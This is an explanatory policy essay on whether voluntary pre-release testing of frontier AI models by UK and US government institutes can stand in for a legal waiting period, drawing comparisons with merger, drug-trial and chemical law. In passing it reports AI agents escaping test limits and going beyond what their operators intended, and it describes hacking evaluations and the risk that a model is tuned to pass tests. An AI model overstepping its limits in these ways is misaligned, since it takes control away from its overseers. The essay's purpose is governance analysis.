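# Voluntary pre-deployment testing of frontier AI models as a substitute for a legal waiting period

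## How frontier models are released and who tests them first

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests an AI model before the company that developed it makes it generally available. In 2024 the leading developers agreed to let a US and a UK government institute test their new models before release. The agreements were voluntary, and no law required developers to wait for the results. By contrast, many countries legally require a company planning a large merger to notify a regulator and wait a fixed time before completing the deal. The question is how far voluntary testing can substitute for such a waiting period.

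Suppose an institute has had a finished model for three weeks. Its biology tests are complete, its hacking tests need another ten days, and the developer wants to launch on Tuesday. If access is voluntary, the institute can ask the developer to wait but cannot require it to. The developer can launch on Tuesday and read the remaining results afterwards, or it can delay the launch, perhaps because the early results worry its own staff or because it wants to stay on good terms with the government. Such a delay is a de facto pause, meaning that customers have to wait for the model even though no law requires the delay and the developer can end it at any time.

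Now suppose a law imposes a thirty-day wait from the date of notice, and Tuesday is day twenty-two. Launching on Tuesday would break the law, whatever the developer thinks of the results so far. The institute gains eight days, two fewer than it needs, because the waiting period ends on a fixed date whether or not testing is finished. The developer may then launch, unless the law also gives the regulator a right to object.

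### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is well behind it now.

Because the category of frontier models keeps changing, rule-makers look for fixed features to define it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Federal Register, used the term "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had to be trained on broad data and have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the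 economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical or biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. That clause matters for testing because the model still has the dangerous ability if the safeguards fail. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but rule-makers still face the problem of deciding which models to cover.

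### From the end of training to general availability

Training produces a very large file of parameters, also called the model's weights. Anyone with this file and enough computing power can run the model, and at this point only the developer has the file.

The developer's own staff usually use the model first, for work such as programming and research, and people outside the company may not know it exists. Accidents can happen even at this stage. The House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) asked the UK's AI minister about reports that several OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) had escaped the limits of a test in July 2026. Three days later, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute had all reported incidents over the summer in which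 agents went beyond what their operators intended. A rule that applies only at public release would come too late to prevent such accidents. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed weak controls on internal use, training and containment among ten gaps in the UK's framework.

Safety work overlaps with internal use. The developer trains the model further to decline harmful requests and builds filters to catch the requests that get through. It also red-teams the model, which the 2023 order defined as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often by adopting an adversary's methods. Outside testers tend to start during this stage, when the model is nearly final. The developer sometimes gives them a version with fewer safeguards or none, so that they can measure the model's capabilities separately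 from how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

The developer then releases the model, often in stages. In a limited preview, only a small group chosen by the developer can use it. Access at this stage can be uneven. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, in 2026. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends critical infrastructure in the United States, still did not have it, according to the think tank IFP. General availability follows, when any customer who signs up or pays can use the model. Most customers use it by sending requests over the internet to computers that the developer controls, and never receive the model file.

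Some developers also publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. People call these models open-weight.

A law that requires developers to wait must specify which of these stages it delays. If it delayed only general availability, a developer could open a preview to hundreds of companies during the wait. A law that also delayed internal use would be much more intrusive, and would need a regulator able to find out which models the company's staff were using.

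### What an evaluation is

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defined evaluations as "thorough assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties" in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper. It named four areas for the early work: abilities that would help someone deliberately cause harm, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and abilities that might lead to a loss of human control.

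In a simple evaluation of hacking ability, testers might set up an isolated network with a known security flaw in one computer and hide a file containing a secret phrase on that computer. They give the model ordinary hacking tools and tell it to find the phrase. They repeat the attempt ten times and count the successes. Then they move to a harder network, which would take a human expert a day to break into instead of an hour. The length of the tasks that a model can reliably complete gives a rough scale for comparing it with earlier models. Narayan reported the UK institute's finding that, for hacking tasks, this length had been doubling every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models had run well ahead of that trend. Doubling every five months is about a fivefold increase in a year, so testers have to keep building harder tests.

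Evaluators do most of their work outside the test run itself. A model's score depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software and tools around it, and IFP points out that evaluators have to experiment to find the set-up that brings out the model's highest abilities. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question contained a mistake.

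A model that completes a task in testing can do it, but one that fails may be unable to, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology used the term "evaluation-capability gap" for the danger that evaluators underestimate what a system can do. It conceded that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's abilities or show that safeguards work, and said it did not aim to designate any system as "safe". "The tests are not done" is therefore an imprecise claim, because there is nearly always another set-up to try. Developers can fairly complain that testing without a deadline could go on for ever, but it is also fair for testers to answer that they might find a problem only in the last week.

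### Why the timing matters

Testers can run much the same hacking test a week before launch or a week after it, but the timing changes what anyone can do with the result.

A bad test result before launch delays the release while the developer retrains the model, strengthens a filter or narrows the group that gets access. After launch, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can still make these changes or switch the model off, but by then other companies have built products on it and paying customers depend on it. Withdrawing the model breaks those products and sends customers to competitors. People with bad intentions will also have had access to the model in the meantime.

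A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw the model, because it can delete only its own copy. Users can also modify the model to remove its safeguards. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described open-weight models as difficult to control once released, and listed safeguards for "irreversible release" as a separate gap. Governments often test these models late. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and the US institute's assessment, which its parent agency NIST published, came after that. An assessment after release can warn people who are thinking of using the model, but it cannot stop anyone from obtaining it.

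Early testing gives a government time to prepare, even when it doesn't delay a release. According to IFP, the US government was underprepared in 2026 when Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought a jump in the ability to carry out large cyberattacks. In the days after release, the White House hurriedly assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting.

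Later testing is still useful because some effects appear only when large numbers of people use a model. In its founding paper, the UK expected to study effects on society partly after release, using usage data and incident reports.

### The two institutes

The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute on November 2, 2023. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented it as a permanent continuation of the existing Frontier AI Taskforce's work. The institute began within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, which makes it large for a body of its kind. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The founding paper stated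 that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Three years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that it still had no guarantee of seeing a model before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the institute as dependent on developers' goodwill. In the autumn of 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed 17 days later.

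The US institute also dates from 2023. The Biden administration set it up after an executive order that year called for ways to test AI systems and reduce their risks "before they are put to use". It sits in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. In *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, NIST described the institute's task as developing tests, evaluations and guidelines, and announced memoranda of understanding that would give it access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its web page now carries the name *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. IFP put the institute's funding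 for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million and estimated that it would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration had assigned to it. In July 2026 the news site Transformer reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that its British counterpart had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. Even with more money, nobody at a US developer or in the federal government would have a legal duty to act on what the institute finds.

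### Notice, access, waiting and approval

People who argue about testing before release often run together four different things that a government may ask of a developer.

- *Notify*: the developer tells the authority what it is about to do, as a householder tells the neighbours that builders will arrive on Monday.
- *Give access*: the developer lets the authority examine the model, as someone selling a house lets the buyer's surveyor look round.
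- *Wait*: the developer holds off for a fixed time, as a couple in England who have given notice of marriage must let about four weeks pass before the wedding.
- *Obtain approval*: the developer holds off until the authority agrees, as a learner may not drive alone before passing the test.

Notice and access both leave the launch date to the developer, who can release a model with the hacking tests half finished. A waiting period legally bars launch until the time runs out, after which the developer may launch if the authority hasn't responded. Under an approval rule, the model stays unreleased until the authority approves it, even if that takes a year. A slow or badly staffed authority therefore harms the public under a waiting period, because models can be released unexamined, but harms the developer under an approval rule, because the launch is delayed.

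A government can ask for any of the four without the others, but some combinations work badly. Testers who get a model without a waiting period have no assurance of time to finish testing it, and if they get thirty days but no model, they can only read the developer's own account of its safety tests. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee therefore treated the lack of power to obtain models and the lack of power to halt their deployment as separate gaps, and Parliament could close either one without the other. The memoranda that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024 covered access. They provided notice only in that an institute learns of a new model when the developer hands it over.

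## How a legal waiting period with a right to object works

When legislatures impose a waiting period, they usually also require the company to hand over information and allow the regulator to object before the period ends. If the regulator does not object in that time, the company may go ahead. This arrangement is an objection window. A complete objection window has seven parts.

1. *A trigger and a duty to notify.* The law defines which acts it covers, often by size, and anyone planning one must tell the regulator first.
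2. *A bar on acting while the clock runs.* Going ahead before the period ends is illegal in itself, even if the act would have done no harm.
3. *A duty to supply information.* The regulator can demand documents, data or tests, and does not have to rely on what the company volunteers.
4. *A power to object or extend, under a stated standard.* The regulator can stop the act or take more time, on grounds that the law sets out in advance.
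5. *Clearance if the regulator stays silent.* Once the period ends without an objection, the company may go ahead and needs no letter of permission.
6. *Penalties for acting early.* A company that does not wait has to pay, often by the day.
7. *Reasons and court review.* The regulator has to explain an objection, and a judge can decide whether it stands.

The duty to notify, the bar on acting during the waiting period, the duty to supply information and the penalties let the regulator review a company's plan before the company carries it out. Without the bar, the arrangement would be little more than a reporting scheme. The stated standard, clearance by silence and court review protect the company from a regulator that is slow, overcautious or hostile. If silence did not count as clearance, an agency could block a product by never making a decision.

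### Merger notification in the United States

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 created a period in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department can object to large mergers. The FTC says the act lets them investigate and challenge harmful mergers before the injury occurs. The timing matters because two companies are hard to separate once they have combined their staff, factories and plans.

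Whether the waiting period applies depends mainly on the deal's value. The threshold was $133.9 million in July 2026, according to *FTC secures record-breaking fines for failure to file HSR* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Polk. The act, section 18a of the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, links the threshold to the size of the economy and exempts some deals, such as ordinary purchases of goods and passive investments in up to 10% of a company's voting shares.

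Buyer and seller each file forms with both agencies and then wait thirty days, or fifteen if the buyer is making a cash offer directly to shareholders. One agency takes the case and can end the wait early, let it run out, or send both companies what the FTC's guide to merger review calls a second request, a demand for business documents and data. Its staff may also interview employees and others who know the industry, sometimes under oath.

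After a second request, the companies cannot close the deal until they have substantially complied with it and then, in most cases, waited another thirty days. The length of the wait therefore depends partly on how quickly they hand over the material. If they think the request is excessive, they can petition a senior official who is not responsible for the case. The agency can extend the wait further only with the companies' agreement or an order from a federal court.

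Companies notified 2,006 deals in the 2025 fiscal year, and the National Law Review reported only 41 second requests, about 2% of the total. The law delays nearly all of these deals briefly and holds up a few for much longer, so the agencies can concentrate their staff on the deals that worry them.

### A contested deal, from signing to court

Edwards Lifesciences, a Californian maker of heart valves, agreed on July 23, 2024 to buy a smaller company, JenaValve, for $500 million in cash and up to $445 million more if JenaValve's product met regulatory and sales targets. A day earlier, Edwards had agreed to buy another small company, JC Medical. JenaValve and JC Medical were the only companies running US trials of a replacement valve inserted through a catheter to treat aortic regurgitation, a disease in which the heart's main valve fails to close and blood leaks backwards. The only treatment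 with US approval was open-heart surgery.

Edwards notified the agencies of its deal with JenaValve and was still waiting to close more than a year after signing. On August 6, 2025, the FTC's commissioners voted 3–0 to challenge the merger, but only a judge could block it. The FTC (2025) went to federal court the same day and warned in its complaint that without a court order the companies could close after 11:59 that night.

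An agency that still objects when the waiting period ends has to sue to block the deal. The companies don't have to prove anything first, and they may close the deal if the agency doesn't sue, or sues and loses.

The judge had to decide only whether to hold the merger until a separate trial inside the FTC, which was due to begin months later and would decide whether the merger was illegal. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), to obtain a temporary order the FTC had to show a reasonable probability that the merger would violate the Clayton Act, which forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The judge also had to weigh the agency's chance of winning against the other public and private interests at stake. Unlike an ordinary litigant, the FTC did not have to prove that waiting for the full trial would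 cause irreparable harm, but the judge had to examine the evidence from both sides rather than accept the agency's word.

In two months the parties reviewed thousands of documents and questioned dozens of witnesses. A six-day hearing began on November 18, 2025. The judge granted the order on January 9, 2026 (FTC, 2026), and gave reasons in a 109-page opinion. Edwards then gave up the deal and withdrew its notification in a letter dated January 13, which is attached to the FTC's *Joint Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

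The case took almost eighteen months from signing to ruling, although the law sets the wait at thirty days. If a regulator held back a frontier model for that long, it would no longer be at the frontier when it came out. Anyone copying the merger system for AI would have to make the second stage much shorter or expect developers to drop contested releases, as Edwards dropped its merger.

### What it costs to act early

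The text of the act still sets the maximum penalty at $10,000 a day, but inflation adjustments had raised it to $53,088 as of July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The penalty did not rise in 2026. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026) to keep the 2025 amounts, because a lapse in government funding meant there was no official inflation figure for October 2025.

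Three oil companies paid $5,684,377 to settle government claims that they acted on an acquisition before the legal waiting period ended. In July 2021 XCL Resources and Verdun Oil, which had the same management, agreed to buy EP Energy for about $1.4 billion. They notified the government of the deal, and the waiting period lasted eight months, until March 25, 2022. According to the government, the contract gave the buyers control over much of EP's business as soon as they signed it. XCL made EP stop drilling new wells, and EP needed the buyers' permission to hire field staff or spend more than $250,000. The companies amended the contract in October 2021, after 94 days of alleged violation by the count in PYMNTS's *Rare FTC DOJ Joint Gun Jumping Action Results in Record Penalty*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia approved the settlement in a *Memorandum Opinion* of February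 4, 2026.

The buyers and EP each paid half of the penalty, or about $30,000 a day per side. The total was about 0.4% of the deal's price. The companies had not formally closed the merger during those 94 days, but the buyers had allegedly started to run the business, and that was the violation alleged. A waiting period for AI models would need a similarly broad prohibition that covered limited previews as well as general availability.

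Edwards paid a larger penalty, over the deal it had not reported. It bought JC Medical for $115 million when the reporting threshold was $119.5 million, and invested $25 million in the seller, Genesis MedTech, in connection with the purchase. The government alleged that the companies had split the money this way to stay under the threshold. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) announced penalties of $12 million, the largest ever for failing to file. Edwards and Genesis deny any wrongdoing. Lawmakers who choose a fixed threshold have to expect such manoeuvres, whether it is set in dollars or in the computing power used to train a model.

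Even at the maximum rate, a year in violation costs a company about $19.4 million, which a buyer in a billion-dollar deal might accept as an expense of the deal. The agencies have stronger tools than the fine. They can ask a court to order a company to comply, and they can sue over a merger years after the waiting period expires, because the act provides that an agency's failure to respond does not bar a later challenge. Companies may therefore close a deal when the period expires without an objection, but they have no assurance that it is lawful.

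### Clinical trials, where the agency needs no judge

The rules for testing new drugs on people work similarly, except that the regulator can object by its own order. Before a US trial of a new drug begins, the sponsor (the company or researcher in charge) sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application containing the results of animal and laboratory tests, details of how it makes the drug, and the plan for the trial. Under part 312 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the trial may start thirty days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, which is an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already under way.

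Under the regulations, the grounds for a hold on a first trial in people include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, misleading information for investigators, and an application that contains too little information to assess the risks. The last ground lets the FDA object when it does not know enough. The FTC, by contrast, has to persuade a judge that harm is reasonably probable. The difference would matter a great deal for AI, because testers may reach the deadline with no firm evidence of danger.

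The FDA can impose a hold on a drug trial by telephone and must explain it in writing within thirty days. The sponsor then corrects the problem or argues that there isn't one, and the FDA has thirty days to respond to a complete answer. A sponsor that still disagrees has to appeal, and the trial stays on hold in the meantime. The sponsor therefore has to start the challenge and bears the consequences of losing it, whereas in a merger dispute the antitrust agency does. Part of the reason is that a court can order a merged company to sell a division but cannot undo an injury to a patient.

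### New chemicals, where silence no longer counts as clearance

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 originally set an objection period for new chemicals too. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least ninety days before it started making a new chemical, and the agency could extend the review by up to ninety more days for good cause. If the EPA took no action in that time, the company could begin production. Companies had to submit the safety data they already had but did not have to run a standard set of tests first, so the agency often had to identify dangers from little data before the deadline.

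In 2016 Congress passed the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which ended the rule that a company could start manufacturing a new chemical if the EPA had not objected by the deadline. The EPA must now make a finding on every new chemical. If it finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", the company may start at once, even if the review period has not ended. If the EPA finds that the chemical presents such a risk or may present one, or that there is too little information to judge, it must impose restrictions, up to a ban.

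The EPA has ninety days to make a finding. If it misses that deadline, the company can no longer start production, as it could under the old law. The company has to wait while the EPA finishes the review, and the agency normally has to refund the company's fee.

### The difference between objection and approval

The 2016 change made chemical review a form of approval, because the company may not go ahead until the regulator is satisfied. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes approval regulation as a system in which companies must show through extensive testing and analysis that a product is safe before they get permission to market it. Objection and approval therefore differ in whether the company may proceed by default and in who has to produce the evidence.

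JenaValve's merger with Edwards would have gone through if the FTC had done nothing, but the company's heart valve could not go on sale in the United States until the FDA approved it. The FDA has 180 days to review an application for a high-risk device, starting when it considers the application complete. If important information is missing, the FDA can send a letter that puts the application on hold. The court in the Edwards case put the average length of the whole process for high-risk devices at eight and a half years. JenaValve got permission for its first small US study in October 2015. Its valve went on the market in Europe in 2021 but still had no US approval in January 2026, while about three quarters of Americans with the disease it treats went untreated.

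Delay is the main argument against requiring approval. The main argument for it is that a regulator with an objection window can stop only the dangers it finds in time. If tests of a frontier model were inconclusive, the developer could release it when the window closed, unless the law allowed the regulator to object for lack of information, as the drug rules do. An approval rule would prevent the release, but somebody would eventually have to certify the model as acceptable, perhaps on evidence that was still inconclusive.

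Approval would also be harder to set up in the United States. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a law giving an agency the power to require it, and that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. They expect courts to accept a licensing system for releases, even if the courts treat models as a form of speech, provided that developers have procedural safeguards.

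### The law for frontier models

As of early December 2026, no US federal or state rule in force, and no UK or EU one, makes developers wait a fixed period before releasing a frontier model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires them to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within fifteen days. The EU's AI Act requires them to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching a set amount of training computation, and to report serious incidents, but they may release the model without waiting for a reply.

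## What developers promised in 2023 and 2024

No law made developers wait before releasing a model, so the British and American governments asked them for promises. Developers made several between May 2023 and August 2024, some spoken and some written. No developer agreed in any of the published texts to a minimum testing time, or to hold back a release until outside testers had finished.

### Downing Street and the White House

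In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and persuaded each of them to let his government test new models before release. No other government had such an agreement at the time, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Sunak announced the agreement in June at a technology conference in London, where he promised "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

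His officials had negotiated that phrase with the companies without settling what it meant. Taken literally, it did not require access before release, since a company could give the government priority on launch day. It also did not specify what the government would get access to. Officials first asked for the models' weights, which would have let them study a model's inner workings. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments would then want the same. Officials soon realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface and dropped the request.

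Testers who used a chat interface sent their questions to the companies' own computers, where staff could in principle watch. Some researchers worried that a company that saw the tests could adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and to let individual testers stay anonymous, while the testers kept classified information out of their questions. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers could ask it about a harmless virus and assume that its advice on a dangerous one would be as good.

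On July 21, 2023, the White House obtained a longer list of promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The first is to "internal and external red-teaming" for risks such as biological weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. The companies were free to choose any independent experts as external testers. Governments first appear in the second commitment, under which companies would "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments, but no company promised to let a government test a model.

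The commitments on particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They therefore did not cover a model that only matched a rival's. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations. By August 2024 sixteen companies had agreed to them, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

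### The summit at Bletchley Park

In November 2023 Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where he announced that governments and leading developers would work together on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released".

*Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's published record of the session on testing, records a more cautious position. The developers present, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, joined the governments in recognising "the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. The participants accepted that external tests should take place both before and after deployment. But each government was to ensure the testing of models "developed within their countries", which for most of these developers meant the United States. Another clause preserved other governments' responsibility to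 protect their citizens from serious risks, but it gave them no way to obtain a model, and no company committed in the statement to providing one.

Accounts differ on which companies had made private promises. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* says that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed before the summit to give the UK institute access to models before release. TIME's account of the Downing Street meeting does not mention Microsoft.

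### The dispute over British access

In February 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that developers were asking the UK institute how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault. People close to the companies pointed out that no law required the developers to change or delay a product because of the tests, and urged the institute to work faster (Gale, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, 2024).

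Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". A government spokesperson said the government would expect companies to "take any relevant action ahead of launching" if tests found risks. Google DeepMind acknowledged working with the institute, and OpenAI and Meta declined to comment, according to MSPowerUser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*.

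In April the news site Politico reported that the arrangement was failing. According to a summary of the article in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, only Google DeepMind had given the institute a model before release, while OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute any time to test it.

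Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that Meta, as an American company, should have to comply only with American regulations. Others at the developers said testing could leak trade secrets and slow releases. A legal waiting period would also slow releases, but it would apply to every developer, whereas a company that waits voluntarily can fall behind a rival that doesn't.

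Readers of the newsletter disagreed about whether the developers had broken a promise. One suspected that the supposed agreement was only the vague Bletchley statement. Another pointed out that the companies had not denied making a commitment when Politico asked them, and concluded that they had violated the spirit of a handshake agreement but no specific written term. The second reading fits the evidence better. Sunak and Hogarth both said publicly that companies had agreed to tests before release, and the reporting on the Downing Street meeting supports them, but nobody has produced a written agreement that a company breached.

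The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, published in May 2024, was more positive. In it, Hogarth described "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before deployment, but he mentioned only one frontier model that the institute had tested before its release, which is consistent with Politico's reporting. Anthropic gave the institute its next model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before launching it in June. In September 2026, however, Anthropic launched another model without first giving the institute access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

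### The institutes' partnership and the Seoul commitments

On April 1, 2024, while developers and the UK institute were arguing, British technology secretary Michelle Donelan and US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo signed a memorandum of understanding between their governments. The UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), describes all the specific plans as things the two institutes "intend to" do: develop a shared approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges, and carry out at least one joint test on "a publicly accessible model", meaning one that a developer had already released.

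No developer was a party to this memorandum, so it gave neither institute a right of access. It let the institutes share information subject to national law and contracts, so a confidentiality agreement with a developer could limit what one institute told the other. In June the UK institute shared its results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the US institute under the memorandum, MeriTalk reported. The US institute therefore had findings from a pre-release test two months before it had its own access agreement.

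The next summit took place in Seoul, where sixteen organisations agreed to new commitments on May 21, 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces them. The signatories included most of the American developers, as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu.ai of China.

Of the promises developers published in 2023 and 2024, the Seoul commitments came closest to committing them to hold a model back. Each developer would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In the extreme, it would commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. But the developer would also judge whether a model had crossed the threshold. Under merger law, Edwards could not define a harmful merger for itself or rule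 on whether buying JenaValve would be one.

Outside testers had a minor role. When assessing risks, developers "should" consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", including those by the government of the country where they have their headquarters. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing their models. The UK co-hosted the summit, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did not have their headquarters there.

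### The memoranda of August 29, 2024

On August 29, 2024, NIST announced that the US institute had signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. These were the first agreements of their kind between the US government and AI developers. Most of what the public knows about them comes from the announcement, which is a few paragraphs long.

Each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive access to "major new models" before and after their public release. This was a clear advance on the earlier White House commitments, which did not specify which government body would get access or that access would come before release. A framework for receiving access is still weaker than a duty to hand over a given model by a given date. A developer could have opened a model to the institute on a Monday, launched it on the Tuesday, and still have provided access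 before release.

The parties would also do joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. NIST described the work as "exploratory research on advanced AI systems", which sounds more like a scientific partnership than an inspection. Such research has no pass mark, and the announcement sets no level of risk that would trigger any action.

The institute "plans to provide feedback" to the companies on "potential safety improvements", working closely with the UK institute. NIST did not announce any requirement that the companies respond to the feedback or wait for it before launching, and it did not promise that the results would be public.

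### The terms that remain secret

NIST declined to release the memoranda, with a spokesperson citing "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. Neither memorandum appears to have become public since. In August 2026 the advocacy group Protect Democracy asked the Commerce Department for records on government review of unreleased models, but its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) sought that summer's review framework, not the 2024 memoranda. A request for the memoranda might produce a heavily redacted copy, because US law lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information.

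Outsiders therefore do not know the terms on which the value of the access depends.

- *Length of access.* In three days testers can run the tests they already have. In three months they can build new ones for abilities they did not expect.
- *What counts as a "major new model".* Developers often bring out a cheaper version of a model, or an upgrade under the same name. It is unclear whether the memoranda cover these, and who decides.
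- *Form of access.* The institute may have had only a chat interface, or also a version with fewer safeguards. Whether the companies could watch the tests, which had worried British officials, is also unknown.
- *Confidentiality.* The companies may have had a right to approve what the institute published or told other agencies.
- *Exit.* If a company could withdraw without notice, its other promises would last only as long as it wanted them to.

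### The legal force of a memorandum of understanding

A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what two parties intend to do. Governments use them to record a plan without giving either side a claim in court. In a dispute, however, a judge would look past the title to whether the parties meant to bind themselves and whether the terms were definite enough to enforce. "The company shall provide" suggests an intent to be bound more strongly than "the company intends to provide." Parties sometimes make a single clause binding, most often the one on confidentiality.

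The texts of the two agreements are secret. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding, and NIST's announcement contains no penalty or other remedy. If OpenAI had launched a model without showing it to the institute, the institute could have complained publicly but would probably have had no legal case. OpenAI would have lost some goodwill in Washington, and how much that mattered to the company would have depended on who was in office.

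NIST did not explain in the announcement why it chose a memorandum, but it had few alternatives. No statute allowed the institute to demand access to a model, and senators had introduced a bill to establish the institute in law only that April. President Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to require developers to report their own safety test results, but it gave the institute no right to run tests itself. A memorandum needed no vote in Congress, and companies that would have fought a legal duty could sign one at little risk.

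The UK institute was in a similar position. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that "we want to preserve our relationships with labs", and that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary regime. A tester that needs a developer's consent to test the next model has a reason to be careful when criticising the current one.

### California's bill and the reasons for signing

California's State Assembly passed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on August 28, and the state Senate approved it the next day, when the institute announced its memoranda. Unlike the memoranda, the bill would have legally bound developers. In the spring, the Center for AI Safety had described it as requiring developers to certify, before release, that they had evaluated and reduced catastrophic risks, and as allowing lawsuits against those that broke the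 law. The bill did not include a waiting period. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all written to Californian lawmakers to express concerns about it.

On the day of the announcement Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "we think it's important that this happens at a national level". Jackson took this as a dig at the Californian bill, and noted that the bill, unlike a voluntary memorandum, carried penalties for violations. The timing alone does not prove that the companies signed to head off the bill, since NIST had hinted earlier that it was discussing testing agreements with developers, according to MeriTalk. But the memoranda gave the bill's opponents a federal alternative to point to while Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign it. He vetoed the bill a month after the announcement.

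The companies cited expertise and national leadership as their reasons. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the institute had "a critical role to play in defining U.S. leadership" in responsible AI development, and hoped the rest of the world would build on the arrangement. Clark said Anthropic would benefit from the institute's wide expertise in testing its models before "widespread deployment". In April he had called such testing very difficult to implement, but the UK institute had since tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, which may have changed his mind. He presented the American agreement as building on that work. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's director, called safety "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation" and described the agreements as "just the start".

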